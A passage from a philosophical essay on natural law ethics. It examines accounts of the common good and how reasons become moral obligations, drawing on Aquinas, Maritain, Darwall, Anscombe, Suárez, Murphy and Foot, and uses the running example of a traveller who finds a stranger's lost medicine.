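Finnis holds the instrumental account of political community. Goyette explains in *Transcendence of the Political Common Good* that Finnis thinks we need the state because individuals and families struggle to protect themselves from violence and maintain a fair economic system on their own. On this account, the traveller has a reason to hand in the bottle because that is how the town's arrangement works. The reason is rather weak, since one lapse won't destroy the arrangement. It is also derivative, because a lost-property office matters only if the people who lose things matter.

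On the distinctive account, which Baur attributes to Aquinas, the common good is fundamentally good because it perfects the community as a whole. A community can have a good that none of its members has alone, just as a team can win although no single player does. This account makes sense of soldiers and other citizens who accept heavy losses. It is less clear why a town's perfection should matter if nobody's life in it goes any better. A town could be well ordered while its people are miserable. A defender can say that such a town isn't perfect, but that makes the town's good depend on its members' good again.

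Baur also has to answer the suspicion that citizens act out of self-interest. Most people pay their taxes only because they expect others to pay, and they expect this partly because the state punishes people who don't. This might suggest that they pay out of fear. Baur replies that if a majority had to be forced, collecting taxes would cost more than it raised, so most citizens must recognise a shared end important enough to justify coercing the few who won't pay. This is a good reply to the claim about fear, but it doesn't show that citizens love the common good more than their own. People who contribute willingly to a scheme from which they all gain may still be thinking of their own gain.

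Murphy prefers the aggregative account. In *Beneath and Beyond the Common Good*, a later chapter of the same book (Murphy 2006), he explains that he wants the common good to support a strict requirement that each of us do our share for the common good of our political community. He uses this requirement to explain why law binds us, so there must be decisive reasons to honour it. The flourishing of all the members is plainly weighty enough to supply such reasons, and he thinks it does so better than the alternatives.

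That seems right about weight, but it reverses Aquinas's order of explanation. If the common good matters because each member's flourishing matters, the traveller already has a reason to care about the stranger without appealing to a whole. The whole adds the idea that each member has a share in meeting others' needs. The traveller needn't meet every need in town, which would leave her no time for concerts, but she can't leave them all to others. When only she has found the bottle and returning it would take up one evening, doing so is plausibly part of her share.

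Suppose the address on the label is a hotel, and the stranger is a tourist. He isn't a member of her political community, so a duty based on its common good doesn't obviously extend to him. Murphy can still appeal to his agent-neutral reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain suggested enlarging the community instead. In *The Person and the Common Good* (1946), he says we should regard a nation's common good as one area in which the common good of a whole civilised society is denser. He admits that this wider society doesn't fully exist yet, so its common good may not give her a duty to the tourist now.

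### Copernicus and the moon landing

Pruss raised a puzzle in 2022 that bears on whether we can treat a common good as a total. Some flourishing seems to belong to species, even though he holds that each organism has its own form, which would lead one to expect flourishing to belong to individuals. Many social insects never reproduce, yet their species does well only if some members do. Human beings have reached the moon, run a mile in four minutes and proved the Poincaré conjecture. It is implausible that all of us contributed, since many of us weren't alive for the moon landing in 1969.

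Pruss suggests that a person's flourishing can include things outside her own life. It is part of my flourishing that humans landed on the moon, just as Poles are rightly proud that Poland produced Copernicus. Each Pole has this good, but Pruss thinks it doesn't multiply with the number of Poles. If it did, it would have been better if Copernicus had been Russian, because there are more Russians to enjoy the distinction. For the same reason, it would be far better for Brazil to beat Belgium at the World Cup.

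His examples are strong evidence against any account that treats the common good as literally the sum of what each member has. Murphy's account can still hold if we understand the common good as a set of goods rather than a total, because a set can include the moon landing once, as one good with many beneficiaries. This is close to what Aquinas meant by a good that is common as a cause.

It is harder to derive a duty from such goods. If Pruss is right, my well-being depends on more than what happens to me, which undermines one picture of self-interest. But a Pole shares in Copernicus's achievement without doing anything, so free riders can enjoy this kind of good too. And returning a bottle of pills isn't the kind of achievement the whole species can take pride in.

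### De Koninck and Maritain

In the 1940s, followers of Aquinas argued over whether the person is subordinate to the common good. Totalitarian governments were demanding that people sacrifice everything to the state, and many Catholic thinkers, often called personalists, responded by stressing the dignity of each person. Charles De Koninck, a philosopher at Laval University in Quebec, thought the personalists conceded too much by treating the common good as foreign to the person.

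He argued that a common good is better for me than my private good because others can share it. The good of a family surpasses that of each member because, for each member, it is also the good of the others. It is not the sum of their private goods, which would be a mere collection. He thought that people who put their private good first would form a society of tyrants, in which the cleverest and strongest ruled and the rest were "frustrated tyrants".

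He considered the objection that a being with dignity is good for its own sake, whereas a part seems to be useful for something else. He replied that rational creatures have dignity because they can know and love God, the end of the whole universe. They exist for themselves in the sense that they can reach this end themselves, while other creatures serve them. But since their dignity comes from this end, they can lose it by turning away from God.

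De Koninck didn't name the personalists he had in mind. The theologian I. Th. Eschmann took him to mean Maritain among others, and complained in *In Defense of Jacques Maritain* (1945, reprinted in 1997) that De Koninck cited no text by any personalist. De Koninck replied at length the same year. Froelich (2008), in *On the Common Goods*, says the reply seems to have silenced Eschmann, and accuses Eschmann of confusing the ways in which an agent and an end can be common. According to De Koninck's reply, also reprinted in 1997, the philosopher Yves Simon thought there was little to fight about, since Maritain rejected the same errors and valued the primacy of the common good just as highly.

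Maritain's own essay partly supports Simon. In it, Maritain says that the common good of society is greater than the private good of each member, and that citizens may have to risk their lives for it. But he distinguishes between a human being as an individual and as a person. As individuals, we are needy members of a species and parts of society. As persons, we have minds, freedom and an immediate relation to God, and each of us is a whole. These are two aspects of one being. A runner puts his whole self into a race, but he does so because of his muscles and nerves, not his knowledge of astronomy. Likewise, we belong to political society as whole human beings, but only because of some of what is in us.

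Maritain concludes that the common good has to "flow back" to the members. A hive has a public good but no common good in the strict sense, because its bees are kept in good condition only for the sake of the hive. He also concludes that a community's demands have limits. A community that taught someone mathematics may require him to teach it to others, but not to accept a theorem because it suits the state. Maritain finds support in Aquinas's remark that a human being is not ordered to the political community "according to all that he is and has".

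De Koninck could reach the same verdict about the mathematician for a different reason. He held that only a higher common good can limit the claims of a lower one, and far more people can share in truth than in the good of any state. So he and Maritain disagree less about what a state may demand than about why. They also disagree about heaven. Maritain says that a single soul enjoying God would be perfectly happy even with nobody to share its happiness. De Koninck insists that even in heaven we must love God as a good that others can share.

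In *Dignité de la personne et primauté du bien commun*, Thomas De Koninck (2014) argues that the dignity of the person and the primacy of the common good imply each other. This is an attractive way to settle the dispute as long as everyone benefits from the common good, but a person whom the community kills does not.

### May the whole sacrifice an innocent part?

A surgeon may cut off an infected hand to save the body. If citizens are parts of a city, it seems that the city may do the same to them. Aquinas applies this reasoning to criminals in the *Summa* (II-II, q. 64), where he compares a dangerous wrongdoer to a diseased limb and concludes that it is praiseworthy to kill him for the common good. But surgeons also remove healthy tissue when they have to. Suppose a mob will burn down a town unless the judge hangs a man he knows to be innocent. In the analogy, that man is a healthy limb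 whose loss would save the rest of the body.

Aquinas forbids this killing. In article 6 of the same question, he says that if we consider people in themselves, it is wrong to kill anyone, even a sinner, because we ought to love the nature that God made in each of them. Killing a sinner can be lawful for the sake of the common good, which sin damages. But the common good can't make it lawful to kill the innocent, because, as Mere Orthodoxy explains his argument, just people preserve that good and are "the chief part of the community".

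This last step is the weak one. If innocent people are safe because they do so much for the community, a lonely invalid seems less safe than a popular mayor. And if a mob will kill twenty just people unless a judge hangs one, the community will lose more of its chief part, the just, if the judge spares him. The idea that we should love each person's nature protects the innocent better, because it doesn't depend on what anyone contributes. But Aquinas lets the common good override that love when he defends killing sinners, so he needs to explain why it can't also override it when the person is innocent.

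He could say that justice is part of the common good, so a town that hangs an innocent man destroys what it is trying to save. Maritain argues similarly that without justice we have the good of a mob of gangsters, not the good of a people. He concludes that a society may oblige its citizens to risk their lives in a just war, but may not decree an innocent person's death, or doom a prisoner in order to test drugs that might save thousands. He notes that armies call for volunteers when a mission means almost certain death.

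This is a much better defence, and it suits each account of the common good. Someone might object that one hanging does less damage to justice than a massacre would. Maritain could answer that justice, like Finnis's rule against killing the innocent, is agent-relative. That answer relies on what we owe to each person, which is where George starts in *Natural Law*. He rejects collectivism for turning the individual into a cog in a wheel, and says that innocent people have a right not to be directly killed, even to prevent a disaster. We can then say that no genuine common good requires their deaths, but this is circular in the same way as the appeal to "true" community, because we must already know their rights to say so.

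Scholars dispute how strict Aquinas's own ban is. Weiss (2017) argues that it covers all foreseeable killing of innocent people, including deaths that soldiers in a just war don't intend. One passage in article 6 fits this reading badly. Aquinas imagines a judge who knows that the accused is innocent, though false witnesses have made a convincing case against him. The judge must look for grounds to acquit him, or else refer him to a higher court. If he can do neither, Aquinas says, startlingly, that the judge doesn't sin by sentencing him on the evidence, because the witnesses are the ones who kill him. The innocent man's complaint against the judge doesn't depend on how much the town would lose by his death, just as the stranger's need for his medicine doesn't depend on whose fellow citizen he is.

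## What turns a good reason into a moral obligation?

A man whom a court condemns for something he didn't do has a complaint, and perhaps so does the stranger whose medicine the traveller leaves on a bench. Having a complaint against someone means more than thinking they acted unwisely. If your neighbour gives up the piano after ten years, you may think she had excellent reasons to go on, but you can't accuse her of anything. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Stephen Darwall (2013) quotes John Stuart Mill's observation that we would like people to do certain things, and may even despise them for not doing them, while admitting that they aren't bound to do them. So even if the traveller has a very good reason to return the bottle, we can still ask whether she is obliged to.

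### Reasons and accountability

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy distinguishes two views of obligation. On what we can call the reasons view, breaking an obligation means responding wrongly to reasons of a certain kind. On the accountability view, something is an obligation only if someone can properly hold us to account for it.

Murphy illustrates the reasons view with a 1977 paper by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that an obligation does more than outweigh opposing considerations. Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to the airport at five in the morning. Her need for a lift is a reason to get up. You also have a reason not to act on some of your reasons for staying in bed, such as your tiredness. Raz calls such a reason "exclusionary". A runner in training might have one too, if she has resolved to ignore her tiredness, but she is only pursuing her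 own goals. Murphy therefore adds that an obligation can't arise simply from the agent's goals, and that a moral obligation must rest on the right sort of value, such as people's well-being. Aquinas held a version of the reasons view (*Summa*, II-II, q. 58, a. 3), since he explained obligatory acts as those that the order of reason makes necessary.

Darwall is the best-known defender of the accountability view. A review of his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the view with a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. If the sergeant merely loved watching soldiers exercise, the private would have a reason to please him. A valid order gives the private a different sort of reason, because he has to answer to the sergeant if he disobeys. Darwall extends this to morality through blame. In *Bipolar Obligation* he argues that an act is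 morally wrong exactly when we could blame someone for doing it without an excuse. When we blame people, we implicitly demand something of them, whereas we can feel disgust or contempt for them without demanding anything.

Darwall agrees with Raz that orders from a genuine authority exclude some of our other reasons, but says in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that they do so because we are accountable to that authority for obeying. He also denies that we can base obligations on how good it would be to fulfil them. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, he makes this objection to T. M. Scanlon. It may be desirable for people to treat one another with respect, but a person can still ask why they are bound to do what is desirable.

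That question is awkward for natural law theorists because they start from what is desirable. They can satisfy the reasons view fairly easily if they have shown that other people's good gives us decisive reasons. Murphy thinks that anyone who accepts the basics of Aquinas's theory of practical reason can hardly deny that it yields obligations of this kind. The accountability view is harder to satisfy, because we could know every basic good and every rule for responding to those goods without knowing who may demand that we follow the rules.

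### Is practical reason enough?

New natural law theorists generally think that practical reason by itself can oblige us. In Church Life Journal, Moschella discusses the question, from Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, of whether everything is permitted without God. She answers that in one sense it isn't, because practical reason gives moral norms their force whether or not we have thought about God. Similarly, she says, a physicist can show that Newton's laws are true without asking where the physical order came from.

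Tollefsen defends a similar position in the online journal Public Discourse, in an exchange with Matthew O'Brien. O'Brien had summarized Aquinas's ethics as saying that we offend God only by acting against our own nature. Tollefsen points out that Aquinas wrote "contrary to our own good", and thinks the difference matters because human goods give us reasons for action in a way that conformity with nature doesn't. In his view, the precepts of natural law are obligatory because we need to follow them to live well with one another and with God.

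But we need many things that we have no obligation to seek. A man with bad knees may need to give up running, but nobody can call him to account if he doesn't. Tollefsen could reply that we can't live well *with one another* unless each of us treats the others decently, so other people have a stake in what we do. This is true. But a café owner also has a stake in whether I buy coffee, and he can't demand that I buy it.

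Some versions of the theory may not even satisfy the reasons view. Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Stephen Evans, God and Moral Obligation, Chapter 3, Part 1* reports an objection by the philosopher C. Stephen Evans to Murphy's *Natural Law and Practical Rationality*. Murphy says that you morally ought to do something if deciding on anything incompatible with it would involve an error in your practical reasoning. But he also allows that a person can reasonably follow a plan of life whose ends are all goods of her own. He holds that requirements of justice apply only within communities, and that reason doesn't require anyone to belong to one. It seems to follow that we might have no obligations to people starving in another part of the world.

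Murphy's agent-neutral reasons make it reasonable for the traveller to return the bottle to the stranger, but if she has planned her life around music and a few friends, she may make no mistake by leaving it. Murphy admits that he wanted to defend a stricter requirement of impartiality but couldn't. Grisez and Finnis include such a requirement among their principles. If they can defend it against an egoist, they have a better claim to have shown that her reason to return the bottle is decisive.

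### Anscombe on law without a lawgiver

Evans says that Finnis's "ought" sounds like Aristotle's, not like the "ought" of moral obligation. The contrast comes from Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). When we say that someone ought to oil a machine, we mean that it will run badly without oil. Anscombe accepts this ordinary "ought", but distinguishes it from a special moral "ought" that sounds like a verdict of guilty or not guilty. She traces the moral sense to Christianity, which took its ethics from the law of the Hebrew Bible, though she adds that the Stoics also believed in a divine law. Later philosophers kept the word after they stopped believing in a divine lawgiver, and she compares them to people who still call things "criminal" after they have abolished and forgotten the criminal courts.

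Kant tried to do without an external lawgiver by saying that we legislate for ourselves. Anscombe thinks this is as absurd as calling every decision a man makes on his own a vote, which he always wins by one to nil. She says that legislating requires superior power.

Her argument shows at most that we should either believe in a divine lawgiver or stop using the moral "ought". It doesn't show that God's commands create obligations. She recommends giving up this "ought" if we can, and notes that Aristotle did ethics without it. A natural law theorist could take this advice and say that the traveller was callous to leave the bottle, and that callous people live badly as human beings. That would be a serious criticism of the traveller's character, but the stranger's complaint is about what she failed to do for him.

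There is also reason to doubt Anscombe's history. If "wrong" once meant "forbidden by divine law", believers in that law couldn't have thought that an act would be wrong even if God hadn't forbidden it. Yet some did, including Francisco Suárez, the Spanish Jesuit who wrote one of the fullest defences of the view that natural law is a command.

### Scotus and Suárez on God's commands

Scotus, Suárez and Locke all thought that natural law needs a divine command to have the force of a precept, but Scotus left much more for God to decide than Suárez did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, Scotus limited natural law in the strict sense to truths that God can't alter, namely that we must not hate God, worship anything else as God or treat God with irreverence. The commandments about other people, such as those against killing and stealing, fit well with these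 truths but don't follow from them, so they depend on God's free choice. On this reading, we have a duty to honour our parents but not our cousins because God willed it so, just as he chose which animals would exist.

Other scholars think this reading makes Scotus's God too arbitrary. If this reading is correct, the traveller's duty looks fragile, because God could have willed otherwise. She would then have owed the stranger nothing, even though he would have needed his medicine just as badly.

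In *De Legibus*, Suárez looks for a middle way between two older views. Gregory of Rimini thought that natural law only points out what is good or bad, and would do so even if God did not exist. William of Ockham thought that no act is bad unless God forbids it, and that God could make any bad act good by commanding it. Against Ockham, Suárez argues that if hating God weren't already bad, God could permit it, which is absurd.

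Suárez replies to Gregory that recognising an act as bad is different from being under a law against it. When I judge that lying is bad, I learn something about lying. If such a judgment were a law, a teacher who pointed out that an act is bad would be making law for her students. God would also be subject to a law, since he too judges that lying is bad. Suárez concludes that God forbids certain acts because they are bad, and that the prohibition adds a special obligation to avoid them. Similarly, someone who vows to do what she already had to do adds a new obligation to the one she had.

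According to Suárez, God could not have failed to forbid what is bad in itself. God was free not to create beings who can reason, but once he had created them he could not govern them foolishly, and a wise ruler would forbid it. So the content of natural law doesn't depend on God's arbitrary choice.

This is much more attractive than the view attributed to Scotus, but God's command explains less on this account. Suárez says that if God issued no prohibition, a bad act would still be bad, and we could still call it a sin and a fault in whoever freely did it. He thinks it would lack only the further badness of contempt for God as lawgiver. He finds the same distinction in Aquinas, who says that moral philosophers consider sin as contrary to reason, while theologians consider it as an offence against God. But if the traveller is already at fault for ignoring the stranger's need, we seem to need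 a command only to explain what she owes God, not what she owes the stranger.

### Command theories today

Robert Adams and Evans have revived the idea that obligations come from God's commands, and they rely on the accountability view. Adams, in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), argues that obligations arise only in social relationships, where one party is entitled to demand something of another. Evans agrees, but he regards natural law as a foundation for his theory rather than a rival. According to the Moral Apologetics summary, he thinks that human nature determines what is good for us, and that God's command turns some of our good reasons into obligations. For example, parents who do nothing for their baby respond unreasonably to the good of a human life they brought into the world. This partly explains their duty, and God's command completes the explanation.

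We can then ask why anyone should obey God. Tollefsen repeats a traditional argument that a command can't oblige us unless we have some reason to obey it, and that the command can't supply this reason by itself. A reviewer of Murphy's *God and Moral Law* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees nothing very puzzling about a command creating an obligation, as when an officer orders his soldiers to charge a hill. But the order obliges them only because he already has authority over them, which is Tollefsen's point.

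Evans accepts that something has to make God's commands binding, and he offers several candidates: we should be grateful to God for everything we have, a good relationship with God is worth more than anything else, and God owns what he has made. Murphy objects to the last, arguing that nobody can rightly own a person. Evans replies that a loving creator isn't like a slave-owner. Gratitude seems the best of these candidates, but it creates a dilemma. If we have an obligation to be grateful before God commands anything, at least one obligation doesn't come from a command. If gratitude is merely good, it's unclear why it should make God's commands binding rather than just well worth following.

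Murphy also objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that if our relationship with God gives God the standing to hold us to his commands, it could equally give him the standing to hold us to natural law. The accountability view may therefore require God, but it doesn't require that his commands create our obligations.

Tollefsen even doubts that "command" is the right word. When he asks his children, "Why don't we do it this way?", he may be using real authority to invite them to join in. Those who refuse miss the chance to act with him and the rest of the family, but he doesn't threaten to punish them. He suggests that God likewise reminds us of the natural law and invites us to cooperate, and that threats of hell are really warnings that we may separate ourselves from God. This picture of God is appealing, but it wouldn't explain obligation, because we may usually decline an invitation. Tollefsen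 can accept this, since he thinks we have the obligation before God says anything about it.

### Murphy's moral concurrentism

In *God and Moral Law* (2011), Murphy gives God a central part in explaining morality without making commands its source. *God & Moral Law* (2013), a review of the book, retells his opening example. You leave a cat in a locked room with a bowl of water, and when you return after a week the bowl is empty. The cat is still alive, and no cat survives a week without drinking, so the cat must be part of the explanation, even though the water could have evaporated. Murphy argues that God, if he exists, must be part of the explanation of morality in the same way, but he isn't trying to prove that God exists.

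With the help of Jeffrey (2021), in *Varieties of Theism and Moral Explanation*, we can set out the argument like this:

1. Moral laws connect features of acts with moral necessity. For example, if an act would be stealing someone's organ, it is morally necessary not to do it.
2. These laws need an explanation.
3. If God exists, he is perfect, and a perfect being is the source of everything else and has immediate control over it.
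4. So if God exists, he is part of the immediate explanation of moral laws, and not only the creator of the beings to whom they apply.
5. The natures of creatures are also part of the immediate explanation. The good of a child's life, for instance, helps to make it wrong to harm the child.
6. So if God exists, he and the natures of creatures together explain why acts are morally necessary.

Murphy uses step 4 against standard natural law theory, which he thinks gives God only a background role, and step 5 against theories on which God's will alone accounts for moral obligation. Wielenberg (2014), in *Mark Murphy. God and Moral Law*, explains the alternative by comparing three views of how a flame burns a piece of cotton. On the first, God keeps the flame and the cotton in existence, and the flame does the burning. On the second, God does all the burning, and the flame is merely the occasion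 for it. On the third, concurrentism, God and the flame burn the cotton together. God contributes general power, and the flame determines the specific way this power affects the cotton.

To apply this to morality, Murphy needs an account of goodness that involves both God and creatures. Adams had said that finite things are good by resembling God. Murphy adds that the resemblance has to suit the thing's kind, so a rhinoceros wouldn't be a better rhinoceros for playing the oboe. Some of these goods make a response morally necessary. If bullies torment a helpless child, the goodness of the child's life, which consists in a human way of resembling God, makes it morally necessary for them to stop. Murphy describes moral necessity as "the pull of divine goodness", which the natures of creatures make specific. The stranger's health would exert such a pull on the traveller.

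Wielenberg objects that on Murphy's theory nothing except God is good in itself. Following G. E. Moore, he calls a thing intrinsically good if its own nature fully explains why it is good. The love between a parent and a child seems to him good in this way, as does the pleasure of an innocent backrub. Murphy has to say that their goodness depends partly on what God is like. Wielenberg adds that Murphy can't dismiss common sense, because Murphy himself appeals to it when he says that a child's life helps to make harming the child wrong.

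Wielenberg's challenge is fair, but common sense may be less definite than he suggests. Most parents would say that loving their children is worthwhile for its own sake, and Murphy can agree. Fewer parents have a view about whether anything outside that love helps explain its goodness, and those who believe in God may well think that something does.

Step 3 is more doubtful. The Notre Dame reviewer asks why a perfect being must explain everything immediately but need not explain everything completely. Murphy needs this combination, but admits he can't show why God's perfection implies the one and not the other. If God had to explain everything completely, human nature would have no role in the explanation. Jeffrey suggests that a loving God might choose not to control the norms by which people live together, out of respect for their freedom. Evans sees no reason why God shouldn't establish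 morality indirectly. The 2013 reviewer wonders whether Murphy has moved very far from Aquinas, who already held that God is the primary cause of everything and that creatures are genuine secondary causes.

Concurrentism also leaves the question of accountability open. Wielenberg reports that Murphy regards moral necessity as closely related to obligation, though perhaps not identical to it. Even if the stranger's health makes it morally necessary for the traveller to return the bottle, we still don't know who may object if she goes to her concert instead.

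### Answering to God

The standard view among natural law theorists is that a good reason becomes a moral obligation when God has the standing to object if we act against it. Stephen Brock, whose 2020 book on Aquinas is discussed in Murphy's Stanford Encyclopedia article, thinks the remorse of conscience shows this. In his view, God made us so that we usually feel remorse when we break the natural law, and God has the standing to impose this consequence. So even people who don't believe in God are answerable to him, though they may not know it.

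This may not amount to holding someone to account. A farmer can use an electric fence to shock his cow whenever she tries to leave the field, but the cow doesn't have to answer to him for trying. Adams and Darwall think accountability requires a social relationship, not merely someone who imposes consequences. Remorse is also an unreliable guide. Anscombe remarks that a man's conscience may tell him to do "the vilest things", and he might feel remorse for failing to do them. We would also need to know what gives God his standing, which Murphy considers far from trivial.

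Moschella makes the more modest claim that reason already obliges us, and that knowing God to be the source of morality deepens our sense of obligation. We trust moral norms more if we see them as guidance from someone who knows and wants our good, as small children trust the rules of loving parents. We also realise that we are always accountable to God, even when no human relationship is likely to suffer. Finally, we owe God a debt of gratitude, which we can partly express by using his gifts well, as a woman may take special care of a necklace because her husband gave it to her.

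Accountability bears more directly on what an obligation is than trust or gratitude does. Trust makes us surer that the norms are sound. Gratitude gives us a further reason to follow them, but this reason concerns what we owe to God. If the traveller returns the pills out of gratitude to God, she has a good motive, but her gratitude doesn't change the stranger's claim on her.

Moschella's points about motivation are more persuasive. The results of our actions depend on many things we can't control. When Kolbe offered to die in place of another prisoner, Franciszek Gajowniczek, the guards might have killed them both. Gajowniczek survived and went home to his wife, but a bombardment had killed their two sons. Moschella argues that belief in a benevolent God gives us some hope that such sacrifices aren't in vain. It also gives us a reason to act well that doesn't depend on results, because our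 relationship with God is at stake whatever happens. She concedes that this hope is rather vague without Christian revelation. Christians also expect a Kingdom of God in which every good effort bears fruit, and she thinks this promise answers the worry about futile sacrifice much more fully.

People can reasonably be less willing to make a great sacrifice when they doubt it will help anyone, and those who trust in providence have less reason to doubt it, though many people without that belief have also made great sacrifices.

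### Who may complain about the medicine?

Other people may be enough to hold us to account, without God. Murphy points out that if God enters into a relationship with us as a free gift, and obligations depend on that relationship, it is hard to see how natural law could oblige us by nature. But human beings live in community by nature. So a natural law theorist could say, as Darwall does, that moral norms are obligatory because members of the moral community may hold one another to them. This differs from the argument that we have duties because community is part of our flourishing, since community's role here would be to provide people who are entitled to object.

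Natural law theorists still have to explain what entitles people to hold others to account. Kantians give the same standing to all rational beings, but natural law theorists want to start from human nature. Murphy suggests that they could appeal to natural law's directive to help others act well, though he thinks this may be too thin. He seems right, since I can help you by correcting your arithmetic without your having to answer to me for your mistakes. He also suggests that they could recognise basic kinds of standing in addition to basic goods. They would then have to explain how we know which kinds there are, just as they do for the goods.

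Darwall distinguishes two kinds of authority, which helps with the traveller's case. If I promise you something, only you can insist on it, release me from it, or forgive me for not doing it. But a bystander can still blame me, and I can blame myself, because each of us can speak as a representative of the moral community. Darwall allows that some acts might be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Wantonly destroying something beautiful may be an example.

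Suppose the bottle contains heart pills, and a station cleaner sees the traveller read the label and walk away. He can reasonably tell her that she can't just leave it there, but he can't excuse her from returning it, though the stranger apparently can. If she phones the stranger and he says he would rather fetch the pills himself than spoil her evening, she may go to her concert. She still has much the same reason to help, since she could spare him a cold walk, but she no longer has to. This suggests that she owed it *to him* to return the bottle, even though she had promised him nothing.

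Philosophers disagree about how duties to particular people relate to morality in general. R. Jay Wallace has suggested that these duties are more basic, and that we should understand moral demands in terms of them. Darwall thinks this is backwards, because we can't understand owing something to a particular person without the more general idea of authority to make demands. Schaab (2022) argues in *Moral Obligation* that small differences between these accounts lead to very different conclusions about the place of obligations in practical reason. Wallace's suggestion has an appeal for natural law theorists because it starts from the person in need.

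In the original case nobody sees the traveller, and the stranger never finds out. On Darwall's view the traveller may still have the obligation, since it depends on who would be entitled to complain, not on whether anyone does. She can also hold herself to account by feeling guilty. The reviewer of Darwall's 2006 book doubts that anyone can literally make a demand on herself, and asks whether the moral community can make demands at all. People scattered along a street in a blizzard can truly say "We are in a snowstorm" without being a group that could make demands on anyone. Two children playing patty-cake could make demands as a group, because they are doing something together. Human beings in general seem more like the people in the snowstorm. This doubt about the community doesn't apply to the stranger, who is one person and could complain himself if he knew.

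If the bottle contains hay fever tablets and the address is an hour away, the stranger would probably be grateful to get it back, but he could hardly complain if the traveller left it where it was. Nor could Gajowniczek have complained if Kolbe had kept silent. So asking who may complain separates duties from acts of generosity in roughly the right place. But to answer that question, we have to consider how badly the stranger needs the tablets and how much trouble it would be to bring them, which are the same facts that gave the traveller a reason to help him. Before we can say that he may hold her to account, we need to know what one person can fairly ask of another.

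## Can human nature ground duties to others without God?

Philippa Foot thought that what people may fairly ask of one another depends on what human life requires. She was an atheist, but she learned a good deal from Aquinas. She told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that Anscombe had advised her to read him, and that he made her see there must be a reason for calling something a vice, even talkativeness. Gorevan (2008) connects her reading of Aquinas with her later view that moral evil is a natural defect rather than something we merely dislike. On that view, if the traveller is wrong to leave a stranger's medicine on a bench, she is defective in roughly the same way as an owl that can't see at night.

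### How we describe a kind of living thing

Foot took the idea of a natural defect from the work of her former student Michael Thompson. Thompson calls statements like "Human beings have 32 teeth" natural-history judgments. They describe a species, so this one is true even though very few people have 32 teeth.

We rely on them, according to Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, whenever we describe what an organism is doing. When a bacterium divides, it reproduces, but when a cell divides in a condor, the bird is only growing or maintaining itself. We couldn't tell which of these was happening without some idea of the kind of creature involved. An inference to a defect then takes only a few steps:

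1. Cats have four legs.
2. This animal is a cat.
3. It doesn't have four legs.
4. So it is defective in that respect.

The first step could remain true even if most cats lost a leg, so a three-legged cat doesn't refute it. Thompson concludes that calling an animal defective is no more mysterious than describing it, because the description already relies on the standard.

Foot adds that the feature must matter in the life of the species. A peacock needs its colourful tail to find a mate. As far as Foot knew, a blue tit doesn't need its patch of blue for anything, so a bird without one is odd but not defective. In plants and animals, features matter mainly for growth, self-maintenance and reproduction. Human beings also reason about what to do, and Foot thinks that human good is not the same as animal good, so choosing not to have children isn't in itself a bad choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia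 of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that she regards vices as defects in how we respond to reasons. We can blame a cruel person, though not a lame wolf, because the person's defect is in her will.

According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"*, John Hare rejects much of Foot's ethics but agrees with her that an oak's roots are good if they nourish the oak. Another essay on the Moral Apologetics site objects that nothing has a purpose unless someone intended it to have one, so if nobody designed us, we are no more meant for anything than a puddle is meant for its hole. But Foot only needs to say what roots contribute to an oak's life, which doesn't depend on how oaks came about.

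The same essay cites David Hull, a philosopher of biology, who argued that if species evolve as Darwin thought, they can't have natures of the traditional kind. Foot's defenders reply that biologists need something like Thompson's judgments to identify what an organism is doing. That reply seems enough to make sense of defective roots, even if the boundaries between species are vague, but it's harder to say whether it also makes sense of a defective will.

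### Promises that bind when nobody would be hurt

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot retells a story about Maklay, a nineteenth-century Russian explorer and anthropologist. A man who worked for Maklay believed that a photograph takes something away from a person, and had made Maklay promise never to photograph him. One day Maklay found the man asleep and was very tempted to photograph him for his research. The man would never have known, but Maklay kept his promise.

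It's hard to explain by the harm to the sleeping man why Maklay was right, since there would apparently have been none. Foot borrows an explanation from Anscombe, in a passage that the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot* reproduces. Anscombe observes that human beings need to get one another to do things without using force. She calls such a need an "Aristotelian necessity", meaning that something is necessary because some good depends on it. We can set out the argument like this:

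1. Human beings can't live well unless they can rely on others to do things that those others might not otherwise do.
2. Force, affection and reward don't secure enough of this.
3. Promising helps to secure it by letting one person bind another's will, but only if a promise still counts when breaking it would do no harm.
4. So human beings need to treat having promised as a reason, even in such cases.
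5. So someone who doesn't is defective in that respect.

Step 3 helps explain Maklay's case. If his promise had lapsed whenever breaking it was harmless, the man would have had to rely on Maklay's opinion of whether photographs do harm, and he had asked for a promise because he didn't share that opinion. Foot compares promising to a tool invented to improve people's lives, but she denies that her argument is utilitarian, since she doesn't judge acts by how good the resulting state of affairs is. She also doesn't think promises bind absolutely. A trivial promise may give way to an unexpected chance to do something one has wanted to do for years.

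In a book summarised by Moral Apologetics, the philosophers David Baggett and Jerry Walls object that a very clever person might overcome his aversion to breaking promises only in cases where breaking one wouldn't reduce the species' flourishing. Foot can reply that the defect is in his will rather than in the effects of his actions. She makes a similar point about a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt.

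This reply assumes that each of us needs to be trustworthy, but meeting the need for promising seems to require only that enough people are. Hare raises a similar difficulty about the wolf, arguing that a trait's usefulness depends on circumstances, so there is no definite answer to how common it should be in a species. One could answer that the man wanted to bind Maklay in particular, and would not have been satisfied to know that most explorers keep their word. That seems right, but it explains the duty by what Maklay owed him rather than by what the species needs.

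The traveller has promised nothing, so Foot would need a different argument for the traveller's duty. When Voorhoeve asked her how to settle which rights people have, she said she would ask how much good depends on a right, much as Anscombe does with promises. Society depends on a strict rule against killing people and taking their tools. But nobody can seriously claim a right not to be annoyed, because annoyance doesn't matter enough.

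By this test the stranger clearly has a right not to have his heart pills stolen. His claim to have someone bring them to him is weaker, but any of us might fall ill among strangers, so human life plausibly requires some readiness to help. But Foot adds, "It is not always rational to give help where it is needed." Foot could therefore say that the traveller should miss her concert to bring heart pills but not hay fever tablets, because people need the first kind of help more.

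### A good human being who fares badly

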